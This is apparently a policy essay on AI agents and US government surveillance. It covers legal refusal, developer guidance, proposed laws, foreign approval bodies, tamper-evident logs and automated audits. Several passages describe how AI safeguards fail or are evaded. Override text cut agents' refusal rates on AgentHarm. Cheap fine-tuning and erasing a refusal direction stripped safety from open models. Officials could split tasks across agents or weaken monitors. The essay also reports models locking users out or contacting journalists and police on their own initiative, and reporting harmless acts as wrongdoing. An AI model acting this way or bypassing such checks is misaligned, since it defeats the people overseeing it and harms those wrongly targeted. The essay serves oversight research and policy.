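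An AI agent judging whether an order is legal could accept the opinion of the agency's lawyers or predict how a court would rule. In October 2001, an agent that deferred to the Justice Department would have helped with Stellarwind. An agent that predicted a court's ruling might have refused to wiretap Americans without a warrant, because FISA stated that it and the ordinary criminal wiretap laws were the exclusive means for such surveillance. But by 2006 the FISA Court had approved the bulk collection of phone records, so either agent would have helped with that programme for years before an appeals court found it unlawful in 2015.

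One objection is that a model trained to refuse illegal orders would give its developer even more power than a contract does. The public can read a published contract, but nobody can be sure from a model's training how it will interpret the Fourth Amendment. O'Keefe and his co-authors have a good answer to part of this objection. They argue that a model that refuses on legal grounds is enforcing the decisions of elected legislators, while one that refuses on ethical grounds is enforcing its developer's. This answer is weaker where the law is unclear, as surveillance law often is.

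A dishonest official could also lie to the agent, which might have no way to check whether the FISA Court had really issued the order the official described. Or the official could split the work among several agents so that each saw an ordinary request. One might be asked to list political donors, another to match names to tax records, and a third to rank tax returns by how likely they were to contain errors.

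The last objection is that much political surveillance might be lawful. An AI agent that followed the law perfectly would still search messages that the NSA had collected properly, and would follow a new executive order as readily as the one it replaced.

### What the developers tell their models

Anthropic's written guidance for Claude goes beyond the law. In January 2026, the company published a constitution setting out the values and priorities it wants the model to have. Like Forethought, Anthropic worries that AI could let people seize power without the cooperation of many others. In the constitution, it asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the order comes from Anthropic.

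Claude's constitution says that to judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether someone is gaining it through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the action is open or relies on secrecy. It adds that existing laws may fail to prevent abuses of power that AI makes possible, so Claude can consider what those laws were meant to protect. One of its few absolute bans is on helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

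Secrecy is a poor test of whether intelligence work is abusive, because lawful wiretaps are secret too. An AI model that treated secrecy as a warning sign would object to much of the agencies' proper work, but if it learned to ignore secrecy, it would miss the warning sign that best fits COINTELPRO.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Versions from 2025 listed "persecution or mass surveillance" among the severe harms that its models should never facilitate, alongside terrorism and genocide. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, one of which is human agency. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

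Anthropic asks Claude to judge whether a use of power is legitimate, while OpenAI relies more on limits it sets in advance. OpenAI's approach is more predictable, which a government customer would like, but it would work less well against an abuse nobody at the company had thought of, or if the company agreed under pressure to move a limit.

Anthropic also limits how Claude may resist. Under its constitution, Claude should decline openly, without lying or sabotaging the work, and for now should rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic argues that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and that mistakes could do serious harm. This is sensible, but in the American cases since the 1960s, disclosure restrained presidents more than refusals did. If a model refused and told nobody, the official could try another model.

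### Experiments on refusal

Nils Köbis and colleagues compared how often people and language models follow instructions to cheat in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants wrote instructions for an agent, either a person or a model, that would report die rolls or income on their behalf, and could earn more if the agent lied. When the instructions called for full dishonesty, people obeyed roughly 25 to 40 percent of the time, depending on the task, and the models roughly 60 to 95 percent. Explicitly forbidding the models to cheat on the particular task reduced their cheating but usually did not eliminate it.

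Telling small lies for money is very different from political surveillance, and developers have since released much better models. But the experiment supported the assumption behind the worry about automation, that machines will do things people would refuse to do.

*AgentHarm* (2025), a test that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute helped write, measured how AI agents respond to openly malicious requests. It contains 110 basic tasks, such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime, that an agent must carry out with simulated tools. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused about 49 percent of them. When the researchers put the same requests inside a standard text designed to override a model's training, GPT-4o refused about 14 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from about 85 percent to 17 percent.

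These models are from 2024, so the exact numbers are outdated. The large drop matters more, since it came from changing only the wording of the task. An official would not need such a crude trick, because a real order would come with a case number, a legal memo and a reason involving terrorism, which would make it look more like legitimate work than anything in the test.

Some models have gone further than refusing. In Anthropic's tests before the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the model sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police when the users were committing serious wrongdoing and its instructions encouraged it to act boldly. In October 2025 Anthropic published Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another in invented situations, and used it on 14 models. Some tried to report a company for plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into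 the sea. A government agency could not use a model that leaked secrets because it mistook harmless acts for wrongdoing, which helps explain why Anthropic later told Claude not to leak.

### Open-weight models and government versions

An agency can avoid a model's refusals by choosing a different model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numerical values that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor its use or cut off access.

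Anyone can also retrain an open model. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues used one graphics processor and less than $200 to remove most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. The retrained model refused only about 1 percent of the harmful requests in two standard tests. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open models depended largely on a single pattern in each model's internal activity. Erasing that pattern required no retraining, and the models then mostly stopped refusing.

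These methods may work less well on newer open models, but an agency would have far more than $200 to spend. It also would not need the best model, since a small, cheap one can label messages as hostile or friendly to the president.

AI companies also make special versions of their models for governments. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it advertised that the models "refuse less" when handling classified information. There are good reasons for this, since an analyst who studies terrorists has to read what terrorists write. But Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. The public therefore cannot assume that the version on a classified network would refuse the same requests as the public version.

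Outsiders cannot test the classified version of Claude. The Defense Department and its cloud providers evaluate each new model before they use it, and Anthropic does not supervise those evaluations. An agency would look for wrongful refusals that get in the way of its work, but it has less reason to check whether the model would refuse an illegal order from the agency itself.

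## Proposed laws and independent approval bodies

A law applies whichever AI model an agency uses, regardless of the supplier's contract or how the model was trained. But a proposal will probably repeat four failures of earlier surveillance laws and overseers unless it addresses them. The government kept its reading of the law secret, as it did with the phone records programme. President Trump dismissed inspectors general and most of PCLOB's members. Officials redefined words so that nearly every American's phone records counted as "relevant" to terrorism, and choosing an American's name from a menu did not count as a query. Congress often lacked the political will to use its powers.

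### The Government Surveillance Reform Act

The broadest proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), or GSRA, which Ron Wyden introduced on 12 March with Republican Mike Lee and one more senator from each party. It would renew Section 702 until April 2030 with much tighter rules. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes first.

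Section 101 of the Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026 would require a warrant or a FISA order before a federal employee could read messages returned by a search about an American. According to the sponsors' summary from Senator Lee's office, employees could still run the search and see records of who had contacted whom without a warrant or order. They could also read the messages without a warrant in an emergency that threatened life, with the American's consent, or to defend against a cyberattack. After an emergency or a cyberattack, they would have 14 days to explain their actions to the FISA Court and Congress.

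The bill defines a query as the use of terms to retrieve information "through manual or automated means", including from a subset of the data. That would cover the FBI's participants filter, which worked on the results of an earlier search. The warrant rule would apply if a search term was associated with a protected person, or if a significant purpose of the search was to find information about one. Protected people include everyone in the United States and Americans abroad.

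This would help the student whom a model identified as an organiser of the consulate protest in Chicago. The analyst didn't ask about anyone by name, but the organisers of a protest in Chicago are probably in Chicago, so the analyst could hardly deny looking for people in the United States. Expecting to find a foreign agent would not excuse the search, because the bill also protects foreign agents in Chicago.

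The word "terms" in the definition is still open to dispute. If a model read every new message and wrote a daily summary of unrest, government lawyers might argue that nobody had used a term to retrieve anything.

Two sections deal with purchased data. Section 201 would stop federal law enforcement agencies from buying personal data about protected people, and section 404 would generally stop intelligence agencies from acquiring datasets that contain it. Both exempt such data when an agency cannot reasonably separate it from the rest of a dataset. Phone location records are rarely labelled by nationality, so agencies might use this exception often. Under section 201, the Attorney General, a presidential appointee, would write the procedures for removing the data and so have some control over how wide the exception is.

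Companies could also still give the government data for free. *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026), an article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, points out that police would need a warrant for location data however they got it, but not for other data that a company volunteered.

Several less prominent clauses address problems that defeated earlier challenges. Section 402 would extend the warrant rule to data collected outside FISA, including under Executive Order 12333. Section 312 would restate that a president can authorise wiretapping inside the United States only under the surveillance statutes, a rule FISA already contained when George W. Bush's lawyers advised that he could override it.

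Section 310 would make it easier to sue over surveillance. Someone who regularly discussed foreign intelligence matters with people abroad, and took reasonable steps to avoid surveillance, would count as injured. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* might have won the right to sue under this definition. But the Supreme Court held in 2021 that Congress cannot create an injury just by declaring that one exists, so courts might reject the definition. If the government claimed that the evidence was a state secret, Section 310 would also let a judge examine it in private instead of dismissing the case.

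The bill would improve pay for PCLOB's staff and protect whistleblowers who go to the board, but it would not restore the board's quorum or protect its members from dismissal. The Attorney General could also delay any provision for up to a year by telling Congress that an agency needed time to build systems or train staff.

### Would a warrant rule stop useful searches?

FAI's article calls the bill a practical way to prevent AI from concentrating power, because it restricts the government's use of Americans' data but does not restrict AI itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that the rule would do little to hinder investigations, since investigators with good reason to suspect an American could usually show probable cause. It cites PCLOB's 2023 report, which said the agencies had not shown that searches for Americans were nearly as valuable as the programme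 as a whole.

George Croner, a former NSA litigator, argues against the bill in *The clock is ticking on America’s most important intelligence program* (Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, 2026). He says that the Constitution does not require a warrant when the purpose is foreign intelligence, and that the FISA Court has said so for years. He describes the court's view fairly, but Congress can give people more protection than the Constitution does, as it did with FISA.

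Croner also finds the bill inconsistent. Its supporters have long said that every search for an American violates the Fourth Amendment, yet they would require a warrant only when someone wants to read the messages a search finds. This is a good point against the constitutional argument, but limiting the requirement in this way also makes it less burdensome. In 2025, 28 percent of FBI queries returned data. If that rate applied to the year's 7,413 query terms, about 2,100 would have returned something, and some of those would not have needed a warrant because they returned only contact records or fell under an exception.

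Even a thousand applications a year would be a lot of work, given that the FISA powers requiring probable cause covered an estimated 49 Americans in 2025. The bill would also cover searches about foreigners in the United States. Croner objects to this in particular, because the FBI would need a court order to read the messages of a Chinese agent or an Iranian terrorist operating in the country. However, the FBI already needs a FISA order to wiretap such a person.

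The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a warrant rule could block early leads. When an agent first finds an American's number in a suspect's contacts, the agent may not have probable cause, and reading the messages might be the quickest way to find out whether the American is an accomplice, a victim or a relative. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board warned that a warrant rule would prevent agencies from discovering threats to the country. The exceptions for consent and cyberattacks would help with known victims, but not with an accomplice whom nobody yet suspected. Congress would have to accept some risk of missing such a person to keep a president's employees from reading Americans' messages without a judge's approval.

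### Making the executive ask Congress first

Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it. Congress could apply the same principle to AI by forbidding agencies to spend money on certain systems, such as tools that search Americans' messages or direct armed force, until it had approved them by law. The approval would have to be an ordinary law because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot control the executive through votes that bypass the president's signature or veto.

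Developers release new models every few weeks, too often for Congress to approve each one. It could instead approve a particular use, such as ranking addresses for immigration raids, and require a new vote every year or two. Agencies would then have a reason to describe their systems as something else, as the Department of Homeland Security may have done with ELITE, its deportation software. Committees might also approve intelligence systems in secret, as they do parts of the intelligence budget.

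Emergency powers need a similar change. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare an emergency and renew it every year. Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency without the president's consent, but since *Chadha*, ending one has required a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. That year, Lee proposed ending emergencies after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue them.

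A 30-day limit would work better for AI surveillance if the law also required agencies to turn the system off and delete what it had collected. Otherwise an agency could keep using the data long after the emergency ended. Congress might still approve every extension, as it has repeatedly renewed surveillance powers since 2001.

### Overseers, whistleblowers and damages

After *Slaughter*, fixed terms and limits on dismissal may not protect an overseer who exercises executive power. The Supreme Court has not decided whether they can protect inspectors general, who only investigate and report.

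A safer course would be to put more oversight inside Congress. A president cannot dismiss the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditing office, who serves a 15-year term. Forethought proposes giving the GAO more capacity to audit national-security AI. The GAO could not order a system to stop, because the Supreme Court has held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Intelligence agencies have long resisted GAO audits, so Congress would need to write the GAO's right of access into law and be prepared to cut off funding if an agency refused.

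Whistleblowers can now reach Congress, but usually through the executive branch. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee with an "urgent concern" reports it to an inspector general, who sends it to the agency's head, who forwards it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 an employee complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from the committees after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern.

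Atkinson told the House intelligence committee that a complaint existed, and the White House released the complaint under pressure. Trump dismissed him the following April. Forethought proposes letting national security whistleblowers talk to Congress directly, which would prevent officials from stopping a complaint by redefining a term. Whistleblowers would still be exposed to retaliation, and a committee would still have to act on the information.

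Letting victims sue the government for damages could make abuse expensive without requiring them to discover which official or AI agent was responsible. FISA lets people sue over unlawful wiretaps, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that they cannot use that provision against the government. Another law allows suits against the government for wilful misuse of some FISA information and sets a minimum award of $10,000. If each of the 19,000 donors in the FBI's improper batch search could win that amount without proving wilfulness, the government would owe $190 million.

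Taxpayers would pay the damages, so a president might not care much about them. People could also sue only if they learned that an agency had searched for them, so damages would be nearly useless unless Congress also required the government to notify victims.

Congress and the courts would need technical staff to use any of these powers well. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when it cut the funding, and Forethought suggests reviving it. Section 307 of the GSRA would let the FISA Court's outside advisers read the court's secret rulings and raise concerns that no judge had asked about. An adviser who understood software might have asked, well before 2024, what the participants filter did.

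### The 2027 defence and intelligence bills

Congress is most likely to pass AI rules as part of the annual defence bill. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the bill for 2026, many meant to speed up the military's use of AI.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, require autonomous weapons to have manual controls and keep records of how they select targets, and create a database of failures and near misses. But it also urges the Defense Department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon office that would test whether these weapons work as expected faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

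The bill is weaker on surveillance. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, had proposed banning three military uses of AI, including domestic mass surveillance (Office of Senator Slotkin, *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager*, 2026). In June she listed her proposal among the things she had worked to include, although she voted against the whole bill (Slotkin, *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee*, 2026). But the Arms Control Association reports that the committee mostly followed a different Democratic bill, whose protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival proposals.

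If a ban doesn't define "mass surveillance", the Pentagon could go on excluding purchased data and incidentally collected messages from the term.

A motion to begin Senate debate on the defence bill failed in July because it received 50 votes to 46 but needed 60, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Negotiators were still working on a final text in mid-November. The Senate intelligence committee sent its own 2027 bill to the full Senate in August. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a classified annex, so the public cannot see everything the committee tells the agencies.

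Another bill would give the Pentagon more information about its suppliers. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would require AI companies with contracts worth $100 million or more to report who can access their models' weights, and any signs that a model had evaded its safeguards. The companies would have 72 hours to report incidents such as the theft of a model. These are sensible security rules, but the reports would go to the defence secretary, and Congress would not learn from them how the department was using the models.

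### Would the frontier-AI bills restrain a president?

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate the most capable AI systems, which the newsletter Transformer compared in December 2026. None has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

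All three proposals are mainly about what companies build, and as Transformer describes them, they would do little to limit how a president's own agencies use AI. They would probably also strengthen the executive, because after *Slaughter* a president could very likely dismiss the new regulator at will. A White House that had punished Anthropic over a contract could then ask the regulator to delay a company's next model.

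But the executive already has much of this influence without a law. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that AI companies now let the government hold back their models because they fear something worse, and that an executive order gives the NSA a central role in deciding which models count as security matters. Leicht wants Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act soon, partly because it would use evaluators outside the government. If outside experts can test a model as well as the NSA can, the agency can less easily claim that only it understands the danger.

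Leicht also warns against waiting for a crisis, when Congress tends to give the executive more power, as it did with the PATRIOT Act in 2001. Acting sooner seems right, provided that the law makes the regulator publish its reasons and lets companies challenge a refusal in court. Even then, the law wouldn't protect anyone from surveillance unless it had separate rules for government use of AI.

### Approval before surveillance in other democracies

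Several democracies require an independent person or body to approve some surveillance before it begins. American judges approve FISA wiretaps in advance, but not each target under Section 702 or most collection abroad.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 introduced a "double lock". A minister decides whether to issue a warrant for interception, hacking or bulk collection, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must then approve it. In urgent cases the commissioner can decide up to three working days after the warrant is issued. The prime minister appoints the commissioners on the recommendation of senior judges and the justice minister, and normally cannot remove one without a vote of both houses of Parliament. In a typical year, the commissioners have refused around 1 percent of warrants or fewer.

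Britain has already loosened one of these rules, partly for the sake of AI. A 2023 review by David Anderson, a lawyer and member of the House of Lords, found that the safeguards on bulk datasets were making it harder for the agencies to train AI models. In 2024 Parliament created a lighter system for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. A judge approves a category of such data, and the agency can then itself approve individual datasets in that category, so the definition of the category matters more than any single approval.

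Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in May 2020 that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of foreigners abroad. The court required independent, court-like control over the service's surveillance and said independent overseers should be able to follow how the service's algorithms work. Parliament responded by creating the Independent Control Council, which began work in 2022. A parliamentary committee elects the six members who make the council's court-like decisions. They are drawn mainly from senior federal judges and serve 12-year terms. The council reports mainly to that committee, which meets in secret, so outsiders can't easily judge how often the council refuses to approve surveillance.

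The Constitutional Court was stricter about AI in a 2023 case on police software in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. It held that automated analysis can invade privacy separately from the collection of the data, and that self-learning systems pose particular dangers because people may be unable to follow how they reach a result. The first point resembles the American argument that searching Section 702 data is a separate Fourth Amendment event.

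In the Netherlands, a three-member review board has checked ministers' approvals for hacking, interception and similar powers since 2018, and its refusals are binding. At least two members must have been judges, and the third has been a technologist. In its first year, the board rejected roughly one request in twenty, a much higher share than in Britain. The law also requires approval for some automated analysis meant to identify people, and forbids the agencies from acting against anyone based on that analysis alone.

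The Dutch agencies complained that the board was slowing their work against foreign hackers. The government then proposed a temporary law that moved some checks from before an operation to during it and let the agencies appeal the board's refusals. Bert Hubert, the board's technical member, resigned in protest in 2022, and the law took effect in 2024. The board had refused requests fairly often, and it lost part of its power within a few years, although nobody dismissed its members.

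Since 2019, Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, a retired senior judge, has had to approve ministers' authorisations for foreign intelligence, cybersecurity and some datasets before they take effect. He considers about a dozen in a typical year, approves most in full and has rejected parts of several. He publishes edited versions of his decisions, so the public can see which activities worried him. He also approves the classes of data about Canadians that the domestic intelligence service may collect for analysis, a task that bears directly on AI.

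A low refusal rate could mean that a judge approves almost anything, or that ministers avoid asking for what the judge would refuse. The Dutch case suggests that a technologist on the panel may help, though one country is weak evidence. All four systems also concentrate on approval before an agency collects data or starts using a dataset. If an AI model can find new things in data the agency already holds, the approval may come long before the harmful step. The GSRA would require a warrant later, for reading search results, from judges whom a president cannot dismiss.

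| Proposal | Secrecy | Dismissal of overseers | Redefinition of terms | Lack of political will |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warrants for searches about Americans (GSRA) | Court sees the request; public does not | Strong: judges decide | Covers automated searches; "terms" is open to argument | Applies daily once passed, but passing it is hard |
| Limits on data purchases (GSRA) | Some reports to Congress | No help | Exception for data that agencies cannot separate | Agencies largely police themselves |
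| Congressional approval of AI uses | Weak if approval is secret | Strong: president cannot dismiss Congress | Agencies may relabel systems | Inaction blocks the system |
| 30-day limit on emergencies | Little help | Strong | President still defines the emergency | Inaction ends the emergency |
| Fixed terms for overseers | Little help | Doubtful after *Slaughter* | No help | Overseers still need Congress to act |
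| GAO audits and technical staff | Good if access is guaranteed | Strong: they work for Congress | Experts can spot relabelling | Congress must fund and use them |
| Direct whistleblowing to Congress | Strong | Helps when an inspector general is gone | Officials cannot block a complaint | Committees may ignore it |
| Damages for citizens | Weak without notice to victims | Strong: judges decide | Courts interpret the terms | Victims can act without Congress |
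| Frontier-AI bills | Outside evaluators may help | Weak: president could probably dismiss the regulator | Regulator decides what is dangerous | Little effect on government use |
| Independent approval body | Depends on what it publishes | Strong abroad; in the US, safest with judges | Britain now approves some data by category | Parliament can weaken it, as the Dutch did |

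## Logs, automated audits and shared authorisation

A judge cannot enforce a warrant rule against a search that nobody recorded, and searches through the FBI's participants filter went unrecorded for about ten years. New laws would work better if agencies' software kept reliable records, alerted someone outside the agency to signs of abuse, and withheld the most sensitive results until several people approved their release.

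### Logs that an agency cannot quietly change

When an FBI agent searches Section 702 data for information about an American, the system stores the search term, the date, the agent's identity and the written reason. Such records have exposed many improper searches. The Record reported that a court document described roughly 300,000 of them, logged between 2020 and early 2021.

But the FBI controls these records. According to DOJ OIG, the Justice Department's lawyers receive copies every week but cannot use the search systems. They sometimes discover problems by watching FBI staff at work, which is how they noticed the filter. The FBI's own auditors did not receive logs from one of its two search systems until March 2025.

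Old records can also disappear. The FBI told PCLOB that it could not reconstruct some figures on past searches because of "the shutdown of a critical system and loss of personnel". The NSA's inspector general also found that staff had not consistently documented the terms they used to search for Americans, according to WRAL's *NSA watchdog finds 'concerns' with searches of Americans' communications*.

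A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. Whenever the software adds an entry, it runs the entry and the previous entry's "fingerprint" through a formula called a hash function. This produces a short string of characters, which is the new entry's fingerprint. Changing one letter of an old entry would change its fingerprint and every fingerprint after it.

The agency would send the latest fingerprint to outsiders every few minutes. If an official later deleted the record of a search for a senator, the log would no longer match the fingerprints the outsiders held. Without those outside copies, the agency could alter the entry and recalculate the fingerprints. Forethought recommends that AI developers similarly store a fingerprint of a model's weights in several safe places, so that people could tell if anyone had altered the model since training.

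The FISA Court and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) would be good places to keep the fingerprints, because a president cannot dismiss the judges or the head of the GAO. The fingerprints would not reveal what the agency had searched for, so secrecy would be a poor reason to withhold them.

But the outsiders would need a full copy of the log to find out what an official had changed. That copy would be dangerous, since it would list everyone the agency was interested in, including suspected spies. One solution is to encrypt the copy and split the key among three holders, so that any two could open it. If the holders were the court, the GAO and the agency's inspector general, the agency could not block an inquiry, and no holder could browse the log alone.

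A good log would also include requests officials rejected. Paul Abbate, the FBI's deputy director until January 2025, told DOJ OIG that he had rejected several searches in politically sensitive categories, some because of "optics". The FBI could not identify them because it records only the requests it approves. DOJ OIG recommended recording them all and suggested a spreadsheet would be enough. The FBI replied that this would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy. Its reply is hard to accept, because a rejected request to search for a president's opponent could be the earliest warning of an abuse.

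A tamper-evident log protects only what the software records, and this is its main weakness. It would not have revealed the filter searches, and it would preserve false entries along with true ones. For example, one FBI employee labelled an American as a foreigner to read the results without writing a justification. An agency could also stop sending fingerprints, but the outsiders would notice within minutes. They might not notice if it copied its data to a system that had no log.

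### Are AI agents easier to audit than people?

Forethought argues that AI systems should be much easier to audit than people because they "think out loud" as they work and leave a trail that other AI systems can search for signs of misconduct. This is plausible. An official can give an improper order in a corridor, and years later investigators have to rely on what people remember. When an AI agent does the work, its software can record every instruction and search, and every file the agent opens.

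But someone has to keep the records and let outsiders read them. Forethought notes that government contracts often require "zero data retention", meaning the AI company keeps no copy of what its customer asked. This protects secrets, but it can leave the agency with the only record. Forethought wants Congress to require comprehensive logs of government AI use and classify them as federal records, which officials generally cannot destroy without the National Archives' approval. A copy held by a court would be safer, because a president can dismiss the head of the Archives, as Trump did in February 2025.

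According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they reach their results. Auditors should therefore rely mainly on what an agent did, such as which database it searched and who received the results. AI can make government easier to scrutinise only if outsiders have access to at least the records of these actions.

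### Checking ten million searches

The FBI currently uses a few thousand search terms a year, few enough for people to check every search labelled as being about an American. PCLOB thinks these reviews probably improved compliance, and DOJ OIG also concluded that they had helped.

If AI agents ran millions of searches, human auditors could check only a sample. Suppose one search in 10,000 is abusive. The chance that a random sample of *n* searches includes at least one abusive search is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 9.5 percent for 1,000 searches and about 95 percent for 30,000. In 2024 Justice Department lawyers checked a random sample of 498 FBI searches labelled as foreign. If abuse were this rare, a sample of that size would have about a 5 percent chance of including any.

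Random checks can reveal that many agents misunderstand a rule, but they are unlikely to catch one official doing a favour for the White House. If an agency ran 10 million searches and only one targeted the president's opponent, a random check of 30,000 would have a 0.3 percent chance of finding it.

Software could instead review all 10 million searches. Suppose that 1,000 of them are abusive, and that the software catches 90 percent of those but also flags 0.1 percent of the proper searches. It would miss 100 abusive searches and produce 900 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve would be genuine. If each alert took two hours to investigate, the work would occupy about twelve people for a year, and the FBI's audit team has seven.

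Better software that flagged only 0.01 percent of proper searches would produce about 1,000 false alerts, and nearly half of all alerts would be genuine. Investigators would still have to look into them, because whether a search was proper can depend on facts outside the log, such as whether the agent really had a tip about a foreign spy. The software would also catch fewer than 90 percent of abusive searches if officials could test different wordings until one passed.

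The agencies have made slow progress with much simpler tools. The FBI planned to launch a "Query Assistant" in August 2025 that rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk and explains which rules the search might break. The tool is a training aid for agents and does not alert a court. One witness told DOJ OIG that agents might rely too much on its scores. Congress also ordered a study of near-real-time monitoring at the FBI, and intelligence officials concluded in May 2025 that the Bureau lacked the resources to introduce such monitoring within a year. Staff described the Bureau's main search system as "antiquated" and "brittle".

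The NSA's inspector general found that a search tool failed to automatically block some searches containing terms known to belong to Americans. According to POGO's *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules*, the agency had not finished building its system for preventing improper searches. Old software and too few staff seem to be bigger obstacles to automated review than the limits of AI.

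### Who would receive the alerts

Forethought suggests sending automatic alerts to a body like the FISA Court or to congressional committees. The FISA Court already receives reports of violations, but the Justice Department writes them. An automatic alert would reach the judges without going through the department, though they would need investigators to follow it up.

Committees can demand documents and testimony, but thousands of alerts would overwhelm them. An article in Just Security on congressional oversight of AI argues that the intelligence committees already ask for too much operational detail. It recommends that they concentrate on strategy and risk, as a company's board should, and have staff who specialise in particular technologies. This is good advice for supervising a budget but not for detecting political spying, because a board that depends on the chief executive's account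 is likely to miss what the chief executive wants to hide.

The GAO could sort the alerts and send the serious ones to the court and to the committee leaders of both parties. Including both parties matters because a chairman from the president's party might prefer to ignore an alert.

The executive could still limit what legislators did with the information. After Congress gave some of its members the right to attend FISA Court hearings, the Justice Department wrote rules that barred observers from taking notes and restricted what they could discuss with colleagues. According to PCLOB, members can attend without accepting the rules, but their staff cannot. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI could audit government systems without revealing sensitive information, or send committees updates in real time. Nobody has yet shown that either would work in a classified agency.

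An agency could disable automated review without visibly switching it off, by raising the threshold for alerts or exempting every search labelled "counterterrorism". The outside body should therefore control the settings and regularly insert fake abusive searches to test whether the software catches them.

Human review is easy to weaken too. The law required the Justice Department to audit every FBI search labelled as being about an American, but that requirement was due to end by 20 April 2026. The department's Office of the Inspector General urged it to continue the audits anyway, partly because the FBI's own auditing office had more than a dozen vacancies. In 2025 the FBI had also moved that office into another division and eliminated the senior post that led it.

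### Approvals that the software enforces

Under shared authorisation, a system will not act until several people have approved. Forethought recommends this for military AI, either by passing orders through several officials or by requiring several senior officials to approve them, possibly with a judicial veto as well. The same method could control searches for information about Americans.

The FBI's current version of shared authorisation is weak because agents apply for approval on a separate form, then type in the approver's name and the date to run the search. In the first year under the 2024 rules, agents ran 49 searches for Americans that met the basic legal test but lacked a lawyer's approval. One agent ran seven searches related to the news media without asking the deputy director, and the lawyer who approved them had not reminded the agent to do so. Staff wanted the approval form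 built into the search system, but the system was too old.

The FBI's system does block searches in one case, when an agent states that the only purpose is to find evidence of a crime. Even if a lawyer agrees that an exception applies, technical support staff run the search instead of the agent. An agent can still get around the block by lying about the purpose.

A stronger system would give each approver a digital key and release results only after all the required people had used theirs. The approvers' independence matters more than their number. Suppose three officials would each refuse an improper request half the time. If they decided independently, the request would get past all three one time in eight. If all three did whatever the White House wanted, a request it favoured would get through every time. At least one key should therefore belong to someone the president cannot dismiss,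 and for searches about Americans a judge is the obvious choice.

The Brennan Center argues in Just Security that court approval would also reduce the need for so many layers of internal review. Agents would have less reason to fear discipline for an honest mistake, because the only penalty for a weak application would be a refusal.

Shared authorisation causes delays. Some requests to the FBI's deputy director waited weeks or months, which could be disastrous if an attack were imminent. Agents can already skip approval when a search could help prevent death or serious injury, and any new system would need a similar exception. That exception would also be the easiest way to bypass shared authorisation, so using it should automatically alert the court.

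### An aide asks for a list of protest organisers

Suppose the FBI has all of these safeguards, and a White House aide phones a senior official there to ask for the names of those organising a march in Washington against the president.

The call leaves no record of what the aide said. The official could refuse, but instead asks the Bureau's AI agent to search the Section 702 messages. A law-following agent might decline, but this one doesn't. The official has to enter a reason, and writes that the White House wants to know who is behind the march. The log stores the request with the official's name, and a few minutes later the court and the GAO receive its fingerprint, but so far the system has only recorded the order.

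The agent finds a dozen names. Because they appear to belong to Americans, the software withholds them until a FISA judge approves their release. The stated reason has nothing to do with foreign intelligence, so the judge refuses and the order goes no further.

A more careful official might claim that a foreign government was paying for the march, and a judge with no investigators might believe it. The aide would then get the list. The log would preserve the claim, and an auditor could later ask for the evidence behind it. The review software might also raise an alert because the official had looked for political organisers without an open investigation. If the official instead claimed that the march threatened lives, the official could see the names immediately and explain afterwards. In both cases the safeguards would produce evidence of the abuse without preventing it.

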